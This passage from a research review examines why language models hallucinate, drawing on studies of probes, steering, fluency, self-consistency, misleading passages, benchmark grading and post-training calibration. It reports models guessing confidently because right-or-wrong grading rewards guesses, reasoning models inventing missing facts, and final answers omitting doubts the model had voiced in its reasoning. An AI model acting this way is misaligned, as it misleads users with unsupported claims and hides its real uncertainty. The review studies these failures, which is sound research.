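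Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to ten or more times their normal strength nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. But when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a hundredfold, the models still answered about 27% of the unanswerable questions, almost as many as without any intervention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signals for abstention are too weak to guarantee it on their own.

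A simpler possibility is that the interventions only appeared to produce answers because they badly disrupted the hidden state. The margin counts every token outside a list of 17 as the start of an answer, including tokens that make no sense in context, so such a disruption is much more likely to look like an answer than an abstention. This would also fit the finding that both removing and amplifying the commitment-promoting components produced more answers. The 97.6% agreement between the margin and the full reply doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on models without any intervention. Kazei's experiments showed that a steered model can easily open a reply in one way and finish it in another.

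### A better decision from the same components

If some useful information is lost when the model adds up the circuit's contributions, a system that reads them separately should make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on these contributions, 16 to 64 numbers per question plus a few summary statistics, to predict whether the question had an answer. Using this prediction to decide whether the model should answer raised the accuracy of the decision from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut the abstention rate on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

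The improvement in the error that the theory sets out to explain is much smaller. Half of the test questions are answerable, so the paper's figures for accuracy and recall imply how many unanswerable questions each method answers:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Unanswerable questions answered: policy | Answerable questions declined: margin | Answerable questions declined: policy |
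|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 24% | 32% | 13% |

The policy mostly corrects unnecessary caution. It greatly reduced unsupported answers on KUQ, hardly changed them on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled them on MuSiQue. KUQ may also be the easiest of the three for a classifier, since the wording of a question about an unsolved problem or a future event can show that it is unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, the classifier has to compare the question with the passage to tell.

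Some of the policy's gain may come from its threshold, which the researchers chose on separate validation data while leaving the margin's threshold at zero. But the policy also raised the AUROC on the test questions from 0.782 to 0.864. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so reading the contributions separately does recover some information. The policy's advantage carried over to two benchmarks it had not trained on. A simple logistic regression on the same numbers captured most of the gain, improving accuracy by 10.6 points.

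### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The policy is a kind of probe, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model was using it. The same objection applies to the 97.4% accuracy in Llama. If later layers don't use what the probe detects, it is misleading to say that the model recognizes the question as unanswerable and answers anyway.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that a probe's high score at reading a model's final answer while the model is still reasoning is not evidence that the model has already decided. The paper also argues that if such a probe fails to train, this is not evidence that the information is absent.

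The objection is worth taking seriously. Itai and colleagues compared abstention directions built from closely matched pairs of questions with directions built from separate datasets. The directions from separate datasets had consistently weaker effects on abstention, probably because they partly captured other differences between the datasets. A probe trained on a benchmark such as SelfAware has the same problem.

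Even with good data, the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best one for changing behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using the formula

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how much the hidden states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, the result is essentially Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to differences that vary a lot from text to text and more to steady ones, which helps a probe separate the groups. But a steady difference may have little effect on the rest of the model.

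For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best directions for steering were closer to the simple difference than the best probes were. Steering and probing directions were less clearly separated for "unknown", the property most relevant to abstention, so the result is more a reason for caution about probes in general than a finding about the probe for "unknown".

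Interventions give more direct evidence. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, using Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, and questions about passages from SQuAD 2.0. They changed the hidden state at the start of the reply so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 score for abstention, which combines how many unanswerable questions it declines with how many of its abstentions are justified, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its exact-match score on answerable questions fell much less, from 87.1 to 82.0.

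This is evidence that the information affects the model's behaviour, but the researchers did the erasing in the last layer, which feeds directly into the output scores. Some of what they erased may have been the decision itself rather than the information behind it.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, added and subtracted a direction in the activations near the middle of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Adding it raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 96.8%, and subtracting it lowered abstention to 19.4%. The direction could also be used to detect unanswerable questions, and it did so better than an ordinary classifier on most datasets it hadn't been built from. A strong effect on abstention was to be expected, because Lavi and colleagues had chosen this direction from many candidates on the grounds that adding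 it made the model more likely to begin the word "unanswerable". Adding it at full strength also raised abstention on answerable questions to 95.2%. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control whether the model abstains, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on it to tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart.

The removal experiment by Nguyen and colleagues answers that objection better. Removing the commitment-promoting components damaged the model's ability to separate the two kinds of question more than removing random components did. The amplification experiment doesn't address the objection, because a component amplified to many times its normal strength can have a strong effect without carrying information about answerability. The policy doesn't address it either.

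Together, these interventions suggest that models use some of the information about answerability that a probe can detect, but they don't show that models use all of it.

### What changes when the prompt mentions the problem?

Prompting is another way to test whether models can use the information. Slobodkin and colleagues told the models that a question might be unanswerable and what to reply if it was. On Natural Questions, paired with passages from Wikipedia, this hint raised Flan-UL2's F1 score for abstention from 13.8 to 83.9. A probe on the hidden states scored 87.3 without the hint and 87.9 with it, so the hint changed the model's behavior far more than it changed how well a probe could detect answerability. However, the models' scores on answerable questions fell by an average of about 8%.

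For questions about a passage, then, much of the problem seems to be that models don't act on the information unless the prompt invites them to. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) supports the view that the signal is real in these cases, because signals of missing information transferred between datasets. Its results don't settle whether questions that nobody can answer share the same representation. The two seemed to differ, but less so when the researchers controlled for vocabulary.

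False assumptions are harder for models to act on. Wagner asked Llama-3.1-8B real questions from the CREPE benchmark, half of which rested on a false assumption, and the model explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the questions whose assumptions were sound. For example, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of those with sound ones.

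Hidden-state probes did only moderately well on such questions, but Qwen, when given the instruction, was no more likely to object to questions that warranted it than to those that didn't. The objection about unused information looks right in this case, because the instruction made the models more willing to object without making them use the information the probes detected.

### Wrong answers to answerable questions

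Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, and their theory may not explain these errors. When a model names the wrong father for a celebrity, the question has no flaw for the model to overlook, and its hidden states may contain little evidence that anything is wrong.

Sadeghi and Becker did test such errors, using questions from PopQA. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it did so in at least four. They excluded any question that the model got right at least once. They then steered the models towards "unknown", limiting the steering strength based on how much it changed the models' predictions on unrelated text.

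Steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, but on confident errors by only 2 to 5 points. Moderate steering can thus make a model abstain when its answers already vary, but it has little effect when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

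## Does fluency override uncertainty?

Nguyen and colleagues traced unsupported answers to an early push towards answering, but they didn't establish where that push comes from. Fluency is one possible source. A plausible detail may fit the text so well that the model uses it to fill a gap, despite internal signs that it lacks the real fact.

Fluency and uncertainty aren't two separate forces inside a model, though. Both affect the same next-token probabilities, so the idea needs a more specific form before anyone can test it. It could mean that:

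- the model prefers the kind of specific detail that the genre calls for, even when it doesn't know the detail;
- the model keeps its text consistent with what it has already written, including its mistakes;
- plausible text in the prompt lowers the model's measured uncertainty, whether or not the text is true.

### The preference for specific detail

Someone who has barely heard of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper can still correctly say he was born "somewhere in Australia". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they know. A speaker who can't do both retreats to a more general claim.

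To test whether models do the same, the researchers had them complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", where the right answer is Victoria. The sentences covered eight kinds of fact, including birthplaces, company headquarters and athletes' positions. To simulate ignorance, the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones that suggested a similar background. They used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice.

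In models with more than about 2 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. A second probe, on the last token before the completion, predicted whether the model would write something specific, such as "Victoria", or something generic, such as "a region in Australia". This probe did no better than chance in the early layers but worked well in the later ones. Yet the models overwhelmingly wrote specific completions for both real and invented names.

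A model might happen to start a specific answer with its first token and then have to finish it. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues also measured the surprisal of ready-made completions instead of letting the models write their own. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text. They compared wrong specific completions with true generic ones. For invented names, the smaller models gave lower surprisal to the generic completions, but the larger models gave lower surprisal to the wrong specific ones. The preference for specific completions also grew when the prompt contained more context about the person.

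The comparison puts the generic completions at a disadvantage because they include phrases like "his hometown" and "his birthplace". Hardly anyone writes that a cyclist "was born in his hometown", since that gives the reader no information. In a sense this supports the fluency claim, because the genre calls for a place name and the model supplies one, but a good predictor of human writing should do the same. The result doesn't show that the model would avoid a more natural but less specific completion, such as naming only the country. The first probe also detects whether the model recognizes a name, which, as with Karpathy's papers, is different from knowing the fact in question.

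### Hedging as a literary convention

If models learn a genre's conventions, they should also learn to hedge where hedging is conventional. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 318-million-parameter model trained only on Classical Chinese, a literary language whose writers often profess ignorance out of politeness.

The researchers gave the model 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about fabricated ones, and measured its perplexity:

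perplexity = e^(average surprisal per token)

Perplexity averaged 31.3 for prompts about real events, 74.7 for fabricated ones, and 132.8 for prompts that added a fictional act to a real event. One of these mixed prompts said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination in 1057, which is true, and added that he presented the art of flight. The model continued fabricated prompts in the same assured style as real ones. For example, when a prompt said that the envoy Zhang Qian returned from India with the art of flight, the model wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

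These figures measure how improbable the prompt is, not how certain the model was of its continuation. They also rise with any unusual phrase. The Chinese for "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", from a real prompt, occurs 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arab Empire, from a fabricated prompt, never occurs. Some of the difference may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording more than knowledge of history.

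When Chen and colleagues asked the model questions, it used phrases such as "does not know" in 8.3% of its replies on familiar topics but only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. In the training texts, a minister may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently and at length. The model seems to have learned to use this formula in reply to the kind of question it usually follows. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, because it rests on seven measurements from successive stages of a single training run. But the hedging rate on unfamiliar topics didn't rise during training, even though the gap in perplexity between familiar and unfamiliar topics widened.

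Seven English and Japanese base models didn't hedge significantly more on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. The English GPT-2 models hedged about 4% of the time on both, and the Japanese models less than 1%. The largest GPT-2 model completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

All these models lack post-training, so the results may not carry over to assistants. "I don't know" is a poor prediction for a base model to make where an encyclopedia would give a date, but developers can train an assistant to give that reply. Claude declined to guess Michael Batkin's sport only in the chat format. But post-training doesn't always stop models from filling in missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out what they were referring to. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but only 27 of the 471 answers they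 attempted stated an assumption or noted that context was missing. About half of the attempted answers were wrong.

### Consistency with earlier text

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models do when they run out of facts by giving them the opening of a numbered list, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Small models tended to repeat earlier items. Models with more parameters, more pretraining or instruction tuning repeated themselves less and invented more, so their failures were more fluent. On lists about made-up people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

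Within single lists, models almost always followed the same order, giving correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. An invented item continues the list without an error as obvious as repetition, but models can apparently keep inventing for only so long. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased invention.

Ivgi and colleagues inferred uncertainty from the lack of further correct answers rather than measuring it. Asking for 25 items also forced the models to continue, although the same trends appeared when the researchers removed the number. Instructions or examples encouraging the models to stop when they ran out of facts made little difference to the Pythia and OLMo models. But Llama 2 and Llama 3 often stopped inventing items and changed the subject, so even some of these older models could break off a fluent list.

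A model can also build on its own mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to solve. GPT-4 wrongly replied that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false justifications it had given across three kinds of question, and GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own.

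Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they committed to an answer before doing any visible work. After "No", a factorization fits the text better than an admission that the number may be prime. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and eliminated errors on the questions about US senators. The recognition rates are less conclusive than they seem because every justification the researchers checked was false, so a model that simply tended to answer "No" would also have appeared to recognize its errors.

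Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long answers from newer models, using web searches to check each claim. The main measure was

relative risk = P(unsupported claim after an unsupported one) / P(unsupported claim after a supported one)

In the Qwen3 family, this ratio rose from 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was still less likely to make an unsupported claim, whether or not its previous claim was supported. After a supported claim, its chance of making an unsupported one was 29%, compared with 74% for the smaller model. Multiplying these chances by the ratios gives about 50% for the larger model and 80% for the smaller one after an unsupported claim.

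The model's uncertainty dropped before its errors stopped. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. When several unsupported claims came in a row, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first. A detector based on semantic entropy would therefore be more likely to miss the later claims.

Errors could also cluster because some parts of an answer are harder than others. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Chakrabarti compared the smaller model's token probabilities with a stronger model's as the smaller one wrote. Where the two diverged sharply, Chakrabarti reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from its average. This prevented 35% to 74% of later unsupported claims. Chakrabarti kept the average disagreement constant so that the smaller model wouldn't just move closer to the stronger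 one. But the stronger model's probabilities still determined which tokens to suppress, so some of the improvement may come from its factual knowledge rather than from breaking a chain of errors.

Directly changing a model's conversation history gives clearer evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers increased the share of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, and the model did worse on a long task as that share rose. Larger models were no less affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

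Reasoning doesn't always provide this protection. According to *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. As in the result with 9,677, a model can recognize a fault in isolation and still continue from it.

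### Plausible context and measured uncertainty

Text from someone else can also mislead a model. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions without context, with a correct passage, and with a passage that another model had rewritten to include a plausible falsehood. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B named "Oliver Trump" as president when the prompt included the claim that he had won the 2024 US presidential election. With only an instruction to think about who had won, the model replied that it didn't know.

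The researchers selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly without context but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. With the passage, the uncertainty scores were lower and less spread out, even though a conflict with what the model had learned might be expected to raise them. The average shift was small in one of the models.

This result depends heavily on the measure. For each token, Zhou and colleagues took the K highest output scores, a₁ to a_K, and calculated

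uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Adding the same number to every score changes this uncertainty value but not the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 10 and 8, the uncertainty is 2/20, or 0.10. With scores of 20 and 18, it is 2/40, or 0.05, yet the more likely token has a probability of 88% in both cases. For each answer, the researchers also averaged only the lowest uncertainty values, which come from the tokens the model was most certain of. Those tokens may be easy words rather than the name or date that makes the answer wrong.

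Entropy, a more familiar measure, gives some support to their conclusion. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), entropy fell after models saw an answer earlier in the conversation, even a wrong one. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices on GPQA Diamond repeated a wrong answer they had seen earlier, although the researchers had picked those answers at random from the options. The models repeated users' errors as well as their own, so they can't have been doing it only to stay consistent with themselves.

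Other kinds of context raise uncertainty. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that entropy rose steadily as researchers added up to ten distracting passages. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed context instead. In one subset of questions, accuracy fell to 5% while the models' confidence stayed at 52%, but entropy rose closely in step with the loss of accuracy. Context may therefore lower uncertainty mainly when it supplies an answer, not merely because it is fluent or on topic.

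The effect on abstention fits this explanation. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small instruction-tuned models to abstain if the passages they received didn't contain enough information. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one, for example by changing the singer Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer". The models answered 14% to 74% of these questions, depending on the model and the dataset, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted name.

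The models had instructions to check whether the information was sufficient, and in the altered passage it was. They also knew little that could contradict the passage, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. The result therefore doesn't show that a fluent passage suppresses the models' uncertainty. Setiawan accordingly concludes that such prompts make models check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is true.

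Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, show that whether a passage misleads a model depends on more than plausible wording. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, one passage might correctly give the wage for 2016, while another falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. Both suggest the same wrong answer. On questions that models had answered correctly without context, true but irrelevant passages made them switch to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and false passages did so 75.4% of the time.

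The models often took account of whether a passage applied to the question, but not reliably. When they correctly judged in a separate test that the true passage didn't apply, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time. The study recorded the models' choices but not their uncertainty, so it can't show whether they were more certain of the wrong answers.

### Is fluency the cause?

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the models represent both whether a name is known and how specific their next phrase will be, but lack a policy that connects the two. They don't conclude that fluency overrides uncertainty. On this reading, nothing suppresses the uncertainty signal, but the model has never learned to become vaguer when the signal is strong. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) supports this view by showing that fine-tuning can teach a model to match the specificity of its claims to its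 confidence.

Another possibility is that models guess because their training rewards it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives errors from training objectives, and its analysis doesn't depend on models predicting one word at a time. If training rewards are the main cause, models' guesses may still be fluent, but fluency doesn't explain why they guess.

Neither alternative easily explains why the same model does worse on the same task when its history contains more wrong answers. The reward for guessing was the same whatever the history, and a general lack of caution should affect performance equally. Consistency is therefore the best supported of the three claims. The preference for specific detail is real in the larger Pythia models, but a missing policy would explain it just as well. The claim about context holds for some passages that state an answer, but the model may be using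 them just as it has learned to use any passage.

Prompts that invite abstention don't separate the fluency account from the policy account, because both predict that models will abstain more when given such prompts. GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The instruction may have supplied a missing policy, but it also put "I don't know" in the prompt, which makes those words a more fitting continuation.

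### What would settle the question?

Researchers could test whether fluency overrides uncertainty by varying how strongly the text calls for a particular continuation while keeping the model's uncertainty about the fact the same. For example, they could ask for the same person's birthplace in a fill-in-the-blank form and in an ordinary conversation. Both settings would allow the model to abstain and use the same scoring. The researchers would measure uncertainty in each setting and compare cases where it was equal. If the form still produced more invented birthplaces, the blank calling for a specific detail would be the likely cause. Changing the scoring separately would show how much the result depends on incentives.

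To test the role of consistency, researchers could present the same false statement either as the model's own earlier reply or as a quotation from someone else. To test the role of context, they could write the same false claim in a polished version and a clumsy one, check that both were equally clear, and measure the probabilities of the words that carry the answer. If uncertainty fell only with the polished version, that would point to fluency. A similar fall with both would suggest that the model was responding to the claim itself.

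None of these studies has all the necessary controls. Wang, Chu and colleagues come closest, since their passages share a question and a wrong answer, but they didn't vary the fluency of a single claim or measure uncertainty. Setiawan graded 200 altered passages for quality and found 26 that no longer read properly, usually because the replacement was the wrong kind of thing. Excluding them didn't change the main result, but 26 passages are too few to show whether models trust a well-written falsehood more than a clumsy one.

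## How do training and grading favour guessing?

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. The inconsistent answers suggest that the model had very low intrinsic confidence, yet it guessed each time instead of declining.

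The paper argues that such guesses arise because a model trained to predict text well must get some facts wrong, and right-or-wrong grading then discourages developers from training it to admit ignorance. This explanation doesn't depend on fluency.

### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern in other people's birthdays would let it work out one it has never seen.

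The paper turns this into a bound by comparing writing with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible false statements, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

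error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own text that falls above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from adding up two kinds of mistake. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E but makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. True statements that the model rejects each have a probability of at most 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E. But a calibrated model writes low-probability text as often as such text really occurs, so false statements must make up the rest of that text.

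When a person's birthday is missing from the training text, one date is true and 364 are false, ignoring leap years. The model has no evidence for any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all 365 dates. It is right on the false half of the test and wrong on the true half, an error rate of 50%. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

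To estimate how many facts are missing, the paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing: count the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the training text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about a fifth of any further mentions would probably be of birthdays the model has never seen. The model may remember the birthdays it saw once. They matter only as a guide to how many it never saw. With N mentions, the bound is

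error rate ≥ share of mentions that are unique − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this example, that comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. This is a percentage of mentions, not people, so birthdays that appear on thousands of pages lower it.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person, but δ would rise to about 20%, and the bound would no longer rule out an error rate of zero. Pretraining discourages this, because a text that mentions someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date. The paper shows that δ is the slope of the training loss when one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down. If δ is large, this simple adjustment would make the model better at predicting text, so training should find it.

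The paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to other researchers who have argued that it is inevitable in general. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. The bound leaves out errors unrelated to missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

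### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training no longer requires a model to match the training text, so it could teach the model to decline to answer. But under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average. If a model guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays, it can expect to score 10 points while making 3,640 false statements, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would score zero.

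*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its guidelines than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper argues that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

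It proposes changing those benchmarks so that each question states a confidence target and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (For a target of 75%, the paper suggests a penalty of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Without a stated target, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the target means one model could do best at every level of caution.

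This remedy works only if models adjust to the penalty, and the experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues and by Moon showed that many barely do. A defender could answer that developers have had little reason to train models to do so while the major benchmarks had no penalties. Changing the prompts of existing models can't settle this, because the proposal concerns how developers would train future ones.

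The argument has a bigger gap between how benchmarks are graded and how models behave. The proof shows what a test-taker should do to maximize its score, but a benchmark can affect a model only through the developer's choices. Developers could also choose training that encourages abstention, so we need to look at what post-training does.

The paper acknowledges other limits, such as treating a long biography with one false date as a single error and not covering questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out. It also argues that web search doesn't solve the problem, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

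### What post-training does to the signal

A calibrated base model makes errors, but its probabilities show how likely those errors are. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for whole answers. They sampled many replies to each question, used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested four datasets and models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters each.

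Base models were reliably calibrated only when they answered in a single word or a sentence, not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated in any style of reply.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument similar to the one about δ. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. It could predict text better by lowering that probability a little in those cases, so pretraining should close the gap. But the model generates one token at a time, so to make this adjustment it must predict, before it starts, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is easy for the capital of France but hard for a maths problem it hasn't worked through. They fully prove only that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve it. They support the claim that pretraining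 produces such a model with partial proofs and experiments.

Rewards for correct or popular replies don't train a model to match its probabilities to its accuracy in the way pretraining does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which show the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Post-training can damage calibration without destroying the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last hidden state before the model's reply to multiple-choice questions. The probes predicted correctness better in instruction-tuned models than in base models of the same size, by 0.08 in AUROC on average. Some of the difference may arise because base models often start with filler words and reach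 the answer later, but the result doesn't suggest that instruction tuning erases the information.

### Wrong answers with the right one available

Yeom and colleagues mainly studied how much probability a model gave to the right answer when it wrote a wrong one. They asked 3,000 short trivia and search questions and added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted answer. For example, the right answer to one question was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C" (for "Cathedral"), about half the total probability. But the single most likely token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 31%, so the model wrote that.

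A wrong answer counts here as a commitment failure if the tokens that could begin the right answer had at least 20% of the probability. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers in nine instruction-tuned models, and the share rose with model size. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Commitment failures | Failures where even the first token was wrong |
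|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (3%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6%) |

The larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures, so the growing share isn't just a result of the shrinking total.

The figure of 16% to 47% probably overstates how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model started with an acceptable token and then went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if the model was always going to continue with "Levine". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. It doesn't arise in the 3% to 10% of wrong answers where the model began with a token that no accepted answer starts with. Even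 in those cases, the right answer can have a 20% probability while the wrong one has a higher probability, so "available" doesn't mean that the model favoured it. The researchers also counted any reply that contained no accepted answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

The comparison with base models is more informative about training. When the first token was wrong, its probability rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen family and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama family. In base models it stayed around 0.30 at every size. The right answer's probability was split between several spellings, as with St Basil's, mostly in small models and base models. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all of that probability was on one spelling, but the wrong answer was more probable.

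This fits the finding by Simhi and colleagues that instruction tuning raises the probability of wrong answers. It means that a large assistant's errors will be harder to spot by reading raw probabilities or setting a threshold on them. Decoding by meaning might correct some answers in smaller models. Yeom and colleagues suggest such a method but didn't test it.

### Does training to reason make models decline less?

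*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how training affects the use of the signal. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on false assumptions, and others leave out something essential. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which nobody can answer without the dog's weight. The researchers also made maths and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

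The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A reply counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem with the question. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may be due to judging errors.

The researchers followed one set of models, Tülu 3, through the stages of post-training. Training on example conversations, and then on data marking which replies are preferred, raised recall for most kinds of question, but recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply after the training on example conversations. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions whose results a program can check, lowered recall.

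That last result comes closest here to testing the incentive argument directly, because the reward, like a benchmark score, depends on getting a checkable result right. But the training tasks also had checkable results, so the model got little practice with tasks it ought to decline. Either the reward or the choice of tasks could have caused the drop. The earlier stages show that not every stage of post-training favours guessing.

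Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models their developers had started from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on maths and science. On one problem with missing information, s1.1 invented the missing facts and used them to solve the problem. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for more tokens, from 512 up to 4,096, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

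Both reasoning models had learned from reasoning that another model wrote, so they were not directly rewarded for correct answers. They may have copied its habit of always reaching an answer. Their reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out, so at least some of the failures happened after the model had stated the problem. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

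The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Model size made almost no difference to how well models abstained. Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

### When the user wants advice

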